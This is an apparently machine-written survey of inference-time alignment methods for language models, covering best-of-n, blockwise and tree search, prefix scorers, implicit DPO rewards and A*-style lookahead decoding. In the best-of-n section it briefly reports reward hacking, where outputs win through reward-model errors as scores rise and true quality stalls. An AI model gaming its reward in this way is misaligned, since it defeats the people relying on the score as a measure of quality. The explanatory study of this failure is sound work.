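# Lookahead, Blockwise and Tree-Search Decoding for Aligning Language Models

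## What it means to search over blocks of text

Lookahead, blockwise and tree-search decoding are methods for steering a language model while it writes, without changing its weights. "Decoding" means turning a model's probabilities into text. In these methods, the model proposes several continuations of the text so far, a second model scores them, and the search continues from only the better ones. Researchers call this inference-time alignment because it happens when a user sends a request, not during training. The more common approach is fine-tuning on human preferences, which *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) describes as computationally intensive and as fixing one alignment strategy in the finished model. Search avoids fine-tuning but needs extra computation for every request. Most of the founding methods date from 2022 to 2024, and their designers tested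 them mostly on models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### From one request to a search problem

A language model writes a response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks, "Were unicorns easily caught in medieval times?" Some sampled responses open with "No. Unicorns are mythical creatures" and others with "Yes, unicorns were considered". A response that opens with "Yes" will probably go on to explain how unicorns were caught.

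The base model is the frozen model that produces these samples. A prefix is the beginning of a response, such as "No. Unicorns are". A reward model, r, takes the request and a complete response and returns a score for a desired quality, such as helpfulness. It might give 3 to an answer that corrects the user's premise and 1 to an answer that invents a hunting technique.

Checking every possible response to find the one with the highest reward is infeasible. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the amount of computation for exhaustive search as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the sequence length. A vocabulary of five symbols yields 125 sequences of three tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 yields about 10^470 sequences of a hundred tokens. Every practical method samples a tiny part of this space, and the methods differ in which parts they sample.

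Judging unfinished text requires a different quantity, the value function V, which gives the expected final reward if the base model finishes a given prefix. One way to estimate V is with rollouts, which are continuations that the base model generates only for scoring and that the software then discards. For example, if the base model finishes "No. Unicorns are" ten times and the ten answers have an average score of 2.9 under r, then V for that prefix is about 2.9. Ten rollouts per candidate take a lot of compute, so Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a separate model to predict V directly from the prefix. A prefix scorer is any function that scores a prefix, whether or not it is a true value function. Ordinary reward models are often used as prefix scorers, though their scores on prefixes can be unreliable.

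### High reward, small drift

Reward alone makes a poor target. Reward models are imperfect, and text that chases their scores too hard can lose the fluency and knowledge of the base model. The methods therefore share a double goal, high expected reward at a small KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the steered distribution π has moved from the base distribution π_ref:

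KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Suppose the base model opens its unicorn answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time, and steering changes these to 17% and 83%. The divergence on that token is 0.17 · log(0.17/0.60) + 0.83 · log(0.83/0.40), or about 0.39 nats, compared with zero without steering.

The usual way to combine the two aims is to maximize expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model π_ref, where β controls the penalty for drift. The exact solution is a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). A large β leaves the base model nearly unchanged, and a β near zero puts almost all the probability on the highest-reward responses. Sampling from this distribution directly would require a normalizing sum over every possible response, which is infeasible, so decoding methods approximate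 it.

How much drift from the base model is acceptable has to be determined by experiment. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, treat a small KL divergence as a sign that the aligned model keeps most of the base model's abilities. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to KL values below 10 nats because they saw significant signs of overfitting to the reward above that level.

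### Best-of-n

The simplest method is to sample n complete responses independently, score each with r and return the one with the highest score. For the unicorn question with n = 8, the base model writes eight full answers and the user sees one.

A short argument bounds how far this moves the output. Line up all possible responses from lowest to highest reward along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Sampling from the base model then amounts to picking a uniform random point. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the rightmost, whose density at position v is n·v^(n−1). The KL divergence of that density from the uniform one is log n − (n−1)/n. Real responses occupy whole stretches of the line, and merging points into stretches can only lower the divergence, so

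KL(best-of-n ‖ base) ≤ log n − (n−1)/n

The bound is 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. Earlier papers treated the formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues disproved this using a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n returns the good output almost every time, and the true divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when each response is improbable, as with long open-ended answers. Beirami and colleagues found it loose at n of about 20 for prompts with few plausible answers, such as one asking for the capital of France.

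The bound also implies that moving D nats away from the base model takes at least about e^(D+1) samples, so 5 nats takes about 400 complete responses. The gains also flatten as n grows. If we draw n + 1 responses from the base model, give n of them to best-of-n, and keep one as the base model's response, the highest-scoring response is among the n with probability n/(n+1), ignoring ties. Best-of-n's win rate against the base model, as scored by the reward model, therefore can't exceed n/(n+1), which is 80% at n = 4 and reaches 99% only at n = 99.

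Best-of-n is a simple but strong baseline. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that it closely tracks the best achievable trade-off between reward and KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that retrain the model, fall short of it. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal when measured by win rate. They also show that best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a response wins because of an error in the reward model. This becomes more likely as n grows and leads to over-optimization, where the reward score rises while true quality stalls or falls.

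Its practical weakness is that the base model finishes every response before any is scored, even those that went wrong in the first sentence. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) attributes the inefficiency to this delay, because a response can go wrong at many points and few samples get through all of them well.

### Steering every token

At the opposite extreme, the scorer intervenes at each token. Mudgal and colleagues showed that the best next-token distribution, for a given trade-off λ between value and drift, is proportional to

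π_ref(next token) · exp(λ · V(prefix + next token))

The steered unicorn figures above come from this rule. If λ is 1 and V is 1 after "Yes" and 3 after "No", the base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become weights of 0.6·e¹ = 1.63 and 0.4·e³ = 8.03, which normalize to 17% and 83%. Expected reward rises from 1.8 to 2.66, and the KL divergence from the base distribution is 0.39 nats.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out that most token-level methods apply a rule of this form and differ mainly in the score they put in the exponent. These methods catch a bad opening immediately, but they call the scorer at every token and need the base model's next-token probabilities. Commercial interfaces increasingly withhold those probabilities, according to the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024).

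### The common loop

Searching over blocks occupies the ground between these extremes. A block is a stretch of M tokens that the base model writes before the next scoring. Nearly all the methods run the same loop, starting from an empty response:

1. Propose: sample K different blocks of M tokens from the base model as continuations of the current prefix. K is the width.
2. Look ahead, optionally: let the base model write d provisional tokens after each block, so that the scorer has fuller text to judge. The number d is the lookahead depth.
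3. Score each candidate with a prefix scorer.
4. Keep the best W candidates, discard the others and throw away the provisional tokens. In the plainest version W is 1; otherwise each surviving prefix gets its own K continuations in the next round.
5. Repeat until the surviving responses are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate searching over blocks of text with eight sampled openings to an answer to the unicorn question. The search drops the openings that accept the question's premise, because they score low. It keeps those that call unicorns mythical and generates four continuations of each.

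Setting M to the full length of the response, with W = 1 and no lookahead, gives best-of-n with n = K, which generates K complete responses in one round and keeps the best. Setting M = 1 gives token-by-token search. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, note that if the candidates at M = 1 are all the tokens in the vocabulary, the loop becomes ordinary beam search, which extends several prefixes in parallel. The exponential rule of the previous section differs only in step 4, where it draws a token at random according to its weight instead of taking the top one. Block methods can also randomize that step. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) does so with sequential Monte Carlo, which resamples candidates in proportion to their weights. Its block version also reduces to the token version at block size 1.

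The arithmetic explains the appeal of the middle. For a response of 256 tokens with K = 8, W = 1 and no lookahead, the software samples 2,048 tokens whatever the block size, but the rest of the bill changes:

| Block size M | Rounds | Candidates scored | Tokens written before the first text is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 2,048 | 1 |
| 32 | 8 | 64 | 32 |
| 256 (best-of-n) | 1 | 8 | 256 |

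The last column matters for a chat product, which can show the user each block as soon as the search accepts it. Searching over blocks also allows more selection for the same number of generated tokens. Four rounds with K = 4 produce 16 blocks, which take as many tokens as four complete responses, but the choices select one path from 4⁴ = 256. Most of those paths are never generated because each round continues only from the previous winner, so the gain depends on the scorer picking well at every step. Repeated selection also adds to the drift, and the KL bound grows with the number of blocks.

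### What a practitioner has to decide

The first decision is the score. A purpose-built value model costs a training run, while an off-the-shelf reward model costs accuracy on unfinished text.

The search also depends on how many candidates it proposes and how many it keeps. Keeping W prefixes instead of one multiplies both generation and scoring by W. When *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) ran beam search over blocks as a baseline, it kept six prefixes and gave each six continuations of up to 30 tokens, so the reward model compared 36 candidates per round. Quamar and colleagues instead vary the width, using more of a fixed budget on the early blocks, for instance 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates rather than 3 in each of four rounds. They tested eight models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets covering harmlessness, sentiment and grade-school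 mathematics. The front-loaded search had a higher win rate over the unsteered model than best-of-30 with the same compute in 31 of the 32 model-dataset pairs. The exception was Pythia-6.9B, the weakest of the eight at mathematics, on the mathematics dataset.

Shorter blocks require more scorer calls, while longer blocks generate more tokens on continuations that have already gone wrong. Looking ahead d tokens generates and discards d tokens for every candidate in every round, so a depth equal to the block size doubles the number of tokens generated. Pruning drops a candidate before it is complete, which saves the tokens it would have used but sometimes discards a response that would have recovered from a bad start.

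## Choosing a score for unfinished text

Until its last round, the search has only prefixes to compare, so everything it keeps or drops depends on a score for text that has not ended. Practitioners get that score in one of four ways:

| Score | What it needs beforehand | Work per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model on the prefix | An existing reward model | One pass of the reward model |
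| Learned value function | Training on prefixes | One pass of the value model |
| Implicit reward | A preference-tuned model and its untuned reference | One pass of each |
| Reward model after a rollout | An existing reward model | d extra tokens from the base model, then one pass of the reward model |

### An ordinary reward model on the prefix

The option that takes the least compute is to score the prefix with a reward model as if it were a whole answer. Scoring takes one forward pass, a single run of the network over the text, while generation takes one pass per token, so *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) rates scoring as considerably less compute-intensive. Frequent scoring still takes a lot of compute. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, counted 5,120 reward-model calls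 per 128-token response for a method that scores candidate tokens at every position, compared with 20 for best-of-20.

This weakness arises because developers train a reward model on pairs of complete responses, pushing the score of the preferred one above the other, and never on unfinished text. Qiu and colleagues tracked one model's score sentence by sentence through an explanation of statistical variance. The score fell by 6.13 when the response reached "you can use the following formula:" and rose by 4.12 two sentences later, when the response began to define the symbols. A low score would be appropriate if the response ended at that colon, but not if the formula is about to follow, and a search that pruned there would lose the response.

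Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, measured the problem on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between pairs of assistant replies. They cut both replies in each pair to the same length and checked whether a reward model still scored the preferred reply higher. It did for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Reward model error explains only part of the difficulty of scoring unfinished text. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge the fragments in place of human readers. At 50 tokens, the fragment these judges preferred came from the better full reply less than 65% of the time. The openings of two replies often don't determine which will turn out better, and no scorer can remove that uncertainty.

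### A learned value function

A learned value function, such as the one Mudgal and colleagues trained, takes about as much compute to run as a reward model of the same size, so the extra work is in getting the training data.

*FunPRM* (2026) describes a common way to train a value model on tasks with checkable answers. The base model finishes a partial solution K times, and the value model learns to predict the fraction of correct completions. This fraction is a noisy label. If the true chance of success is 50%, a label based on eight completions has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

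Process reward models score reasoning step by step, but papers define the score in two different ways. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines it as the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far, which is a value function. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines it by whether each step is correct, while noting that other authors use the value definition. A search needs the value, which can differ from correctness. For example, a true statement that leads nowhere is a correct step with a low value.

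Xie and colleagues adapted a reward model to score unfinished text without using rollouts or new human labels. They cut each preference pair at random points and trained the model to rank the preferred reply's prefix higher. They dropped a truncated pair if a reference reward model ranked it the other way, and gave more weight to pairs that the reference model separated clearly. On HH-RLHF, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base model and a beam search over chunks, the retrained reward model raised the share of wins and ties against unsteered text from 66% to 70%, as judged by GPT-4. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, the share rose from 68% to 74%.

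A value function is specific to one base model, because V is an average over the ways that model would finish the text. A stronger model may recover from openings that a weaker one cannot, so the value function needs retraining, or at least rechecking, when the base model changes.

The averaging also gives a way to test a supposed value function. If V is right, later scores may rise or fall, but the average change must be zero. The change must also be uncorrelated with the earlier score, since any correlation could have been used to improve that score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) runs tests of this kind on reward models. It also gives an example of legitimate score changes in a model trained to score consistently over time. When the model scores the answer "It is Rome" to the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the score dips during the filler words and climbs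 sharply at "Rome". The score falls if the answer continues to "Rome, GA".

### The implicit reward of a preference-tuned model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The tuned model can then serve as a reward model. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the reward of a response as β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the untuned reference. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so this log-ratio is a sum of per-token terms, and adding up the terms for the tokens in any prefix gives that prefix a score.

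There is a good theoretical reason to use that partial sum. DPO aims at the distribution introduced earlier as the best trade-off between reward and drift, π*(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Define the soft value of a prefix p as

V_soft(p) = β · log of the average of exp(r(y)/β), over the ways π_ref could finish p

This quantity lies between the average reward and the highest reward reachable from p. It is close to the average when β is large and to the maximum when β is small. To get the probability that a response drawn from π* begins with p, add up π*(y) over all responses y that begin with p:

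π*(p) = π_ref(p) · exp(V_soft(p)/β) / exp(V_soft(prompt)/β)

The denominator is the normalizing constant, which is the same average taken before any token of the response exists. Taking logs and multiplying by β gives

β · log [π*(p) / π_ref(p)] = V_soft(p) − V_soft(prompt)

Qiu and colleagues derive the same identity one token at a time. Each token's log-ratio equals the change in soft value that the token causes, so the sum of the log-ratios equals the total change from the prompt. V_soft(prompt) is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking.

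In the unicorn example, let β be 1, and suppose every answer that opens with "Yes" earns a reward of 1 and every answer that opens with "No" earns 3. Steering raised the probability of "No" from 40% to 83%, a log-ratio of 0.73, and lowered that of "Yes" from 60% to 17%, a log-ratio of −1.27. The two log-ratios differ by 2, the same as the difference in reward.

In practice the identity is approximate, because it assumes that training reached the exact optimum. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies a mismatch in a close relative of DPO that learns from correctness labels. Training fits the log-ratio of the whole sequence, but the search uses partial sums. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit rewards with ordinary reward models built from the same data and language model. The implicit versions relied more on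 superficial token-level cues and often generalized worse to new text.

Qiu and colleagues compared several versions of the score in their tree search by win rate against best-of-128, with GPT-4 judging responses of up to 384 tokens. The plain sum won 61.5% of comparisons. A version that gives later tokens less weight won 62.1%, a difference well within the error of about 3 points. Using the tuned model's log-probability alone, without subtracting the reference, cut the win rate to 21.7%. That score favours text that was already likely before preference tuning, and subtracting the reference isolates what the tuning changed.

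In the same tree, an ordinary reward model won only 51.7%, which supports the implicit reward at that length. At 768 tokens, the weighted implicit reward no longer had an advantage, winning 51.3% against 53.0% for the ordinary model. Qiu and colleagues also warn that the implicit reward can compare only responses of the same length. In a search over fixed-size blocks, candidates have the same length until some end early.

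### A reward model after a rollout

The remaining option is to generate a rollout from each candidate, which lengthens the text instead of changing the scorer. If the rollout runs to the end of the response, its reward is an unbiased but noisy estimate of V, since the same prefix can lead to good or bad responses. If the rollout stops after d tokens, the reward model still has to score unfinished text, but that text is d tokens longer.

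Rolling out each candidate before scoring it requires no training and gives the reward model text closer to what it was trained on. However, eight candidates with 200-token rollouts add 1,600 discarded tokens to each round. Rollout depth is part of the design of the search procedure.

### Do early scores predict final ones?

An ordinary reward model is the easiest scorer to obtain, so its accuracy on unfinished text matters. Three papers from 2024 came to different conclusions about it.

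In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) built a method that stops weak candidates early, which only works if early scores are informative about final ones. In their example, a user asks for help stealing from a bank account. One response opened with a refusal and scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 at the end. Another began to explain how hackers work and scored −1.88 partway through and −0.50 at the end. Across 1,000 responses to one prompt, they found a substantial correlation between scores at 256 tokens and final scores. Stopping every response that scored below the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the same answer, though that cutoff is known only in hindsight. They also computed correlations separately for 100 prompts and describe partial and final rewards as positively correlated.

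Li and colleagues argue that where the text is cut matters most. Their method, CARDS, resamples one segment at a time and ends each segment where the base model becomes uncertain about the next token, on the theory that uncertainty marks the start of a new idea. They found that an ordinary reward model picked the better of two responses almost as accurately at these boundaries as on full responses, and that it did better than Qiu and colleagues' weighted implicit reward. Scores at these boundaries also correlated strongly with final scores, more so than scores at fixed-length cuts.

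Qiu and colleagues then tested that claim with the same reward model and uncertainty threshold. They cut responses at a third of their length, or at the last semantic boundary before that point. They found a slightly higher correlation with semantic boundaries, but concluded that there was "barely any correlation" in either case.

Quamar and colleagues made a fourth measurement, scoring responses after each block of 32 tokens. Their result belongs with the others here because their scorer, which they call a process reward model, is a general preference model with 0.3 billion parameters.

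| Test | Reward model | Prompts | Response length | Cut point | Correlation with final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Mistral-7B | One plotted, 100 in a follow-up | Not fixed | 256 tokens in the plot | Substantial |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | HH-RLHF | Up to 128 tokens | Semantic boundaries | Strong |
| Qiu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | One from AlpacaFarm | Up to 192 tokens | One third, with and without semantic boundaries | Barely any |
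| Quamar and colleagues | DeBERTa, 0.3B | 50 from HH-RLHF | Up to 128 tokens | 32 to 96 tokens | 0.51 rising to 0.97 |

Li and Qiu used the same reward model, so the choice of model cannot explain the conflict between them. The share of the text already written partly explains it. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, offer a toy model in which every token adds an independent amount of equal variance to the score. The correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L tokens is then √(τ/L), which is 0.50 at a quarter of the text, 0.58 at a third and 0.87 at three quarters. Quamar and colleagues report 0.51 after a quarter, close to the toy model's value, and 0.97 after three quarters, which is above it. A cut at 256 tokens also gives a reward model far more text than a cut at a third of a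 192-token response, which falls at 64 tokens or earlier.

The toy model still predicts much more than "barely any" at a third, and the mix of prompts is the most likely reason for the gap. Some responses to the bank request are refusals and others give instructions, and the first sentence usually shows which. Answers to a harmless factual question may all start alike and differ only in a detail near the end. Sun and colleagues expect the correlation to vary from prompt to prompt. Qiu and colleagues tested a single prompt, which is enough to show that early scores can fail, but not how often.

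Pooling responses to different prompts can also inflate the correlation between partial and final scores. Some prompts get high rewards whatever the response, so a scorer that only detects those prompts will show a high correlation without helping to choose between candidates for the same prompt. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between scores of the first 100 tokens and of the full response, using five responses to each of many instructions. Some of those responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their partial and final scores were identical, which raised the correlation further.

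Li and colleagues go beyond correlation and suggest that the reward model approximates V at semantic boundaries. Their own data are evidence against this. They found that longer prefixes score higher on average, so they raised CARDS's acceptance threshold over the course of a response. A true value function would not trend upward in this way, because it already includes the expected effect of the text to come. The reward model may still rank prefixes of equal length well, which is all a blockwise search needs.

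### Evidence from process reward models

Scorers trained on intermediate steps should do better, and Cheshmi and colleagues tested this on mathematics in 2025. They found that early scores correlated with later ones at above 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. In a separate test halfway through a step, a linear regression on the early scores explained 63% of the variance in the later scores for one process reward model and 72% for another.

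These numbers look much stronger than the earlier ones, but they come from an easier prediction task. The "final" score in this work is the score at the end of the current reasoning step, not at the end of the solution. An accurate forecast of that score is little help in predicting whether the argument will still be sound ten steps later.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) later tested directly whether such scores pick good prefixes. It ran a beam search with Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of mathematics problems, keeping four prefixes and drawing up to 12 continuations from each. A value model trained only on whether final answers were correct remained competitive, while a process reward model trained on automatically assigned step labels (pseudo-labels) did substantially worse. The paper's own method, which combines both kinds of supervision, beat the outcome-trained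 model by 4.9% on both sets at the widest setting with a 4-billion-parameter scorer. Step-level training therefore helps only if the labels are good, and outcome labels are a reasonable starting point for training a prefix scorer.

### A check to run before building the search

Results from other people's prompts and models are weak evidence of how well a prefix scorer will work on one's own, and measuring this directly takes little compute. A developer can sample ten complete responses from the base model for each of ten typical prompts, then cut each response at the point where the search would first score it, replacing any response that ends before that point. The développer can then score the 100 prefixes with the intended prefix scorer and the 100 complete responses with the final reward model.

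Kendall's rank correlation, computed for each prompt, measures how closely the early and final scores agree in ranking the responses. It equals the share of response pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Quamar and colleagues found a value of 0.42 after their first block, which means that early and final scores agreed on 71% of pairs. With ten responses per prompt, chance alone produces values of around ±0.25, so a single prompt is weak evidence. The average over ten prompts has a chance error of about 0.08, so an average above 0.16 is unlikely to be due to chance.

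The calculation must be done separately for each prompt because the search only compares candidates for the same prompt. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which predicts the success of coding agents from unfinished attempts, makes the same point formally, stating that a score can be off by any constant shared by all candidates in a group, and can distort the gaps between them, as long as it ranks them correctly.

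A low average can mean that the scorer is poor or that the text was cut so early that the prefix doesn't yet determine the outcome. One way to distinguish these cases is to have the base model finish each prefix several times and correlate the prefix scores with the average rewards. If the correlation rises sharply, the scorer is tracking V and the single completions were noisy. If it stays low, the scorer needs replacing. The check is also worth repeating on candidates that share their first few blocks, because the search has to choose between such candidates after the first round, and they are harder to tell apart than independent responses.

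## Looking ahead in the style of A* search

Route-finding programs also have to choose between unfinished paths, and the standard method is A* (pronounced "A-star"). Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published it in 1968 while working on Shakey, a mobile robot that could plan its own movements. Lookahead decoding uses the same scoring rule as A* but doesn't have the guarantees of A*.

### How A* finds the best path

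A* keeps a list of open paths, called the frontier, and gives each path a number

f = g + h

The cost of the path so far is g, and the heuristic h is an estimate of the remaining cost. On a road map, g could be the distance driven and h the straight-line distance to the destination. A 60 km route that ends 40 km from the destination in a straight line has f = 60 + 40 = 100. A* removes the path with the lowest f from the frontier, extends it along every possible next road and adds the extended paths to the frontier. It stops when the path it removes has reached the destination.

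A* finds the shortest route if h is admissible, which means that h never overestimates the remaining distance. Straight-line distance is admissible because no road is shorter than a straight line. Suppose A* removes a finished route of 120 km from the frontier. Any other route must continue a path still on the frontier, and those paths all have an f of at least 120 km because A* always removes the path with the lowest f. A finished route can't be shorter than the f of the path it continues, so no other route is shorter than 120 km.

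### From roads to sentences

In text generation, each prefix is a path and each new token is a road. A token's cost is its negative log-probability, so adding costs corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Decoding usually maximizes a score instead of minimizing a cost, which flips the signs. Then g is the log-probability of the prefix, h estimates the score still to come, and an admissible h never underestimates that score.

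If the only aim is to find the most probable response, h = 0 is admissible, because log-probabilities are never positive, so further tokens can't raise the total. In the unicorn question, suppose again that "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.4. Suppose also that the most likely way to finish after "Yes" has a probability of 0.3, and after "No", 0.9. A* extends "Yes" first, but the best finished answer there has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. "No", at 0.4, is now the best path on the frontier, so A* goes back to it and finds an answer with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. No path left on the frontier has a higher probability, so the search ends. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, would have chosen "Yes" and returned the answer with half the probability.

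Constraints make the heuristic harder to choose. If the response must contain the word "snow" and earns a bonus for it, one admissible h gives the full bonus to every prefix that could still include the word. Nearly every prefix could, so this h barely guides the search. The frontier also grows quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, extending 100 prefixes leaves about 5 million open paths in memory.

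### NeuroLogic A\*esque decoding

*NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) keeps the sum of g and h from A\* but replaces the open frontier with a small beam. It extends NeuroLogic, an earlier method that forces a language model to include or avoid given words.

The user writes the constraints as a list of clauses, all of which the text must satisfy. Each clause offers alternatives, as in

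(run or runs or running or ran) and (dog or dogs) and (not cat)

The search then repeats these steps for every token:

1. Extend each of the k surviving prefixes by candidate next tokens, and drop any that break a constraint.
2. Score each candidate by its log-probability so far, plus a bonus for a phrase in progress. If the text must contain "apple tree", a prefix ending in "apple" earns half the bonus.
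3. Write a lookahead of d tokens after the candidate. At each position, read off the probability that the base model gives to each phrase still missing. Add λ times the log of the highest such probability, where λ sets the weight of the future against the past.
4. Sort the candidates into groups, to keep them diverse, and select the high scorers from each group.
5. Discard the lookahead and continue from the selected prefixes.

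The lookahead only has to reach a point where the missing word would be likely, even if the word itself doesn't appear, so a single continuation gives a graded score instead of a yes or no.

Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that must mention snow and whose next word could be "summer" or "winter". Suppose the base model gives "summer" a probability of 0.4 and "winter" 0.25, and that "snow" reaches a probability of 0.01 in the lookahead after "summer" and 0.3 after "winter". The log-probability of the text so far is 0.47 higher with "summer", but the log-probability of the constraint is 3.40 higher with "winter". "Winter" scores higher overall whenever λ is above 0.47/3.40, or about 0.14.

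A greedy lookahead takes the most likely token at each step and yields one continuation. A beam lookahead runs ordinary beam search for d steps and returns several likely continuations, and a sampled lookahead draws continuations at random. If a lookahead produces several continuations, the score uses the best one. Lu and colleagues found that all three methods performed similarly and that greedy lookahead ran fastest.

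### What lookahead added

Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a small language model by later standards. The table compares NeuroLogic with the version that adds greedy lookahead. BLEU measures how much a text overlaps with human-written references, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Model | Constraints met, without and with lookahead | BLEU, without and with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from given concepts (CommonGen) | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 97.7%, 97.8% | 26.7, 28.2 |
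| The same | GPT-2, off the shelf | 96.7%, 97.1% | 24.7, 28.6 |
| English–German translation with required terms | Two-layer transformer | 95.1%, 95.8% | 26.5, 26.7 |
| Descriptions from data tables | GPT-2, fine-tuned on 0.1% of the data | 97.6%, 100% | 47.6, 49.2 |
| Questions from keywords | GPT-2, off the shelf | 90.6%, 100% | 11.2, 14.7 |

NeuroLogic already met most constraints on the first three rows, so lookahead could improve that measure only slightly. It still produced better sentences, because looking ahead lets the search choose earlier words that fit a required word that comes later. Given the words "cut", "piece", "use" and "wood", NeuroLogic produced "Piece of wood used for cutting." without lookahead and "A man cuts a piece of wood using a circular saw." with it. Human raters gave off-the-shelf GPT-2 with lookahead an average of 2.70 out of 3 on CommonGen, above every fine-tuned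 system in the comparison.

Lookahead helped most where the base model was weakest. In generating text from data tables, it added 1.6 BLEU points when GPT-2 was trained on 0.1% of the training data and 0.5 points when it was trained on 5%. In translation, lookahead raised the use of required terms from 93.7% to 96.5% on sentences with two or more such terms, though there were only 36 such sentences.

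Lu and colleagues also tried lookahead without constraints, using the log-probability of the continuation as h. On short stories, it raised the average human rating of beam search from 2.32 to as much as 2.63.

NeuroLogic A*esque Decoding tested different lookahead lengths on CommonGen, using greedy continuations. Quality and coverage improved up to a depth of about 5 to 7 tokens and then declined. The paper attributes the decline to the distant future being hard to approximate. A greedy continuation follows only one of many possible paths, and the longer it gets, the less it indicates about the others.

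### Which guarantees are lost

The small beam removes the guarantee of finding the best response. A* can return to a prefix it passed over, as it did with "No", because the prefix stays on the frontier, whereas beam search deletes any prefix that falls outside the beam. An admissible heuristic would not restore the guarantee, since an optimistic estimate for a poor prefix can push the prefix of the best response out of the beam.

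The heuristic is also inadmissible. When the goal is to maximize a score, an admissible heuristic must never underestimate the best score the search can reach. A complete rollout can underestimate that score but never overestimate it, because the search could reach the same continuation and might find a better one. A lookahead that stops early can err in either direction, because it also leaves out the tokens after the cut, which would lower the score.

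Other properties of A* depend on the same conditions. On a finite problem, A* finds a solution if one exists, but a beam search can discard every prefix from which the constraints could still be met. A* stops only when no better solution can remain, while a beam search stops when its prefixes end or reach the length limit. If weighted A* multiplies an admissible heuristic by a factor such as 1.5, the path it returns has at most 1.5 times the cost of the best path. The weight λ resembles that factor, but the bound doesn't carry over to an inadmissible heuristic. Beam search gives up these guarantees but needs memory for only k prefixes.

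### A rollout as a sample of the value function

For tasks without word constraints, a reward model usually scores the lookahead, and the score serves as an estimate of V. The kind of error in this estimate depends on how the rollout is generated.

Suppose the base model completes prefix A with an answer worth 3 in 60% of cases and an answer worth 0 otherwise, and always completes prefix B with an answer worth 2. The expected reward V is then 1.8 for A and 2 for B. If greedy decoding from A produces the answer worth 3, a search that uses greedy rollouts scores A at 3 and always picks it over B. Repeating the rollout can't correct this bias, because greedy decoding produces the same text each time.

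A single sampled rollout is right on average, but in this example, 60% of the time it scores A at 3 and so picks the wrong prefix. Averaging ten sampled rollouts per prefix lowers that error rate to 38%. Reducing the standard error of A's estimate to 0.2, the gap between the two prefixes, takes 54 rollouts. *Sampling for Quality* similarly proves that, in its sequential Monte Carlo sampler, the extra error from estimating the future vanishes as the number of rollouts grows.

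Greedy optimism can be justified if the search will later sample several continuations of A and keep the best. The search then has a good chance of getting the answer worth 3, so A may be the better choice. V applies when the base model finishes the text without further selection.

A short rollout may also stop before the reward can be determined from the text. In *DeAL*, Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) give the example of checking whether a response is harmless and within ten words.

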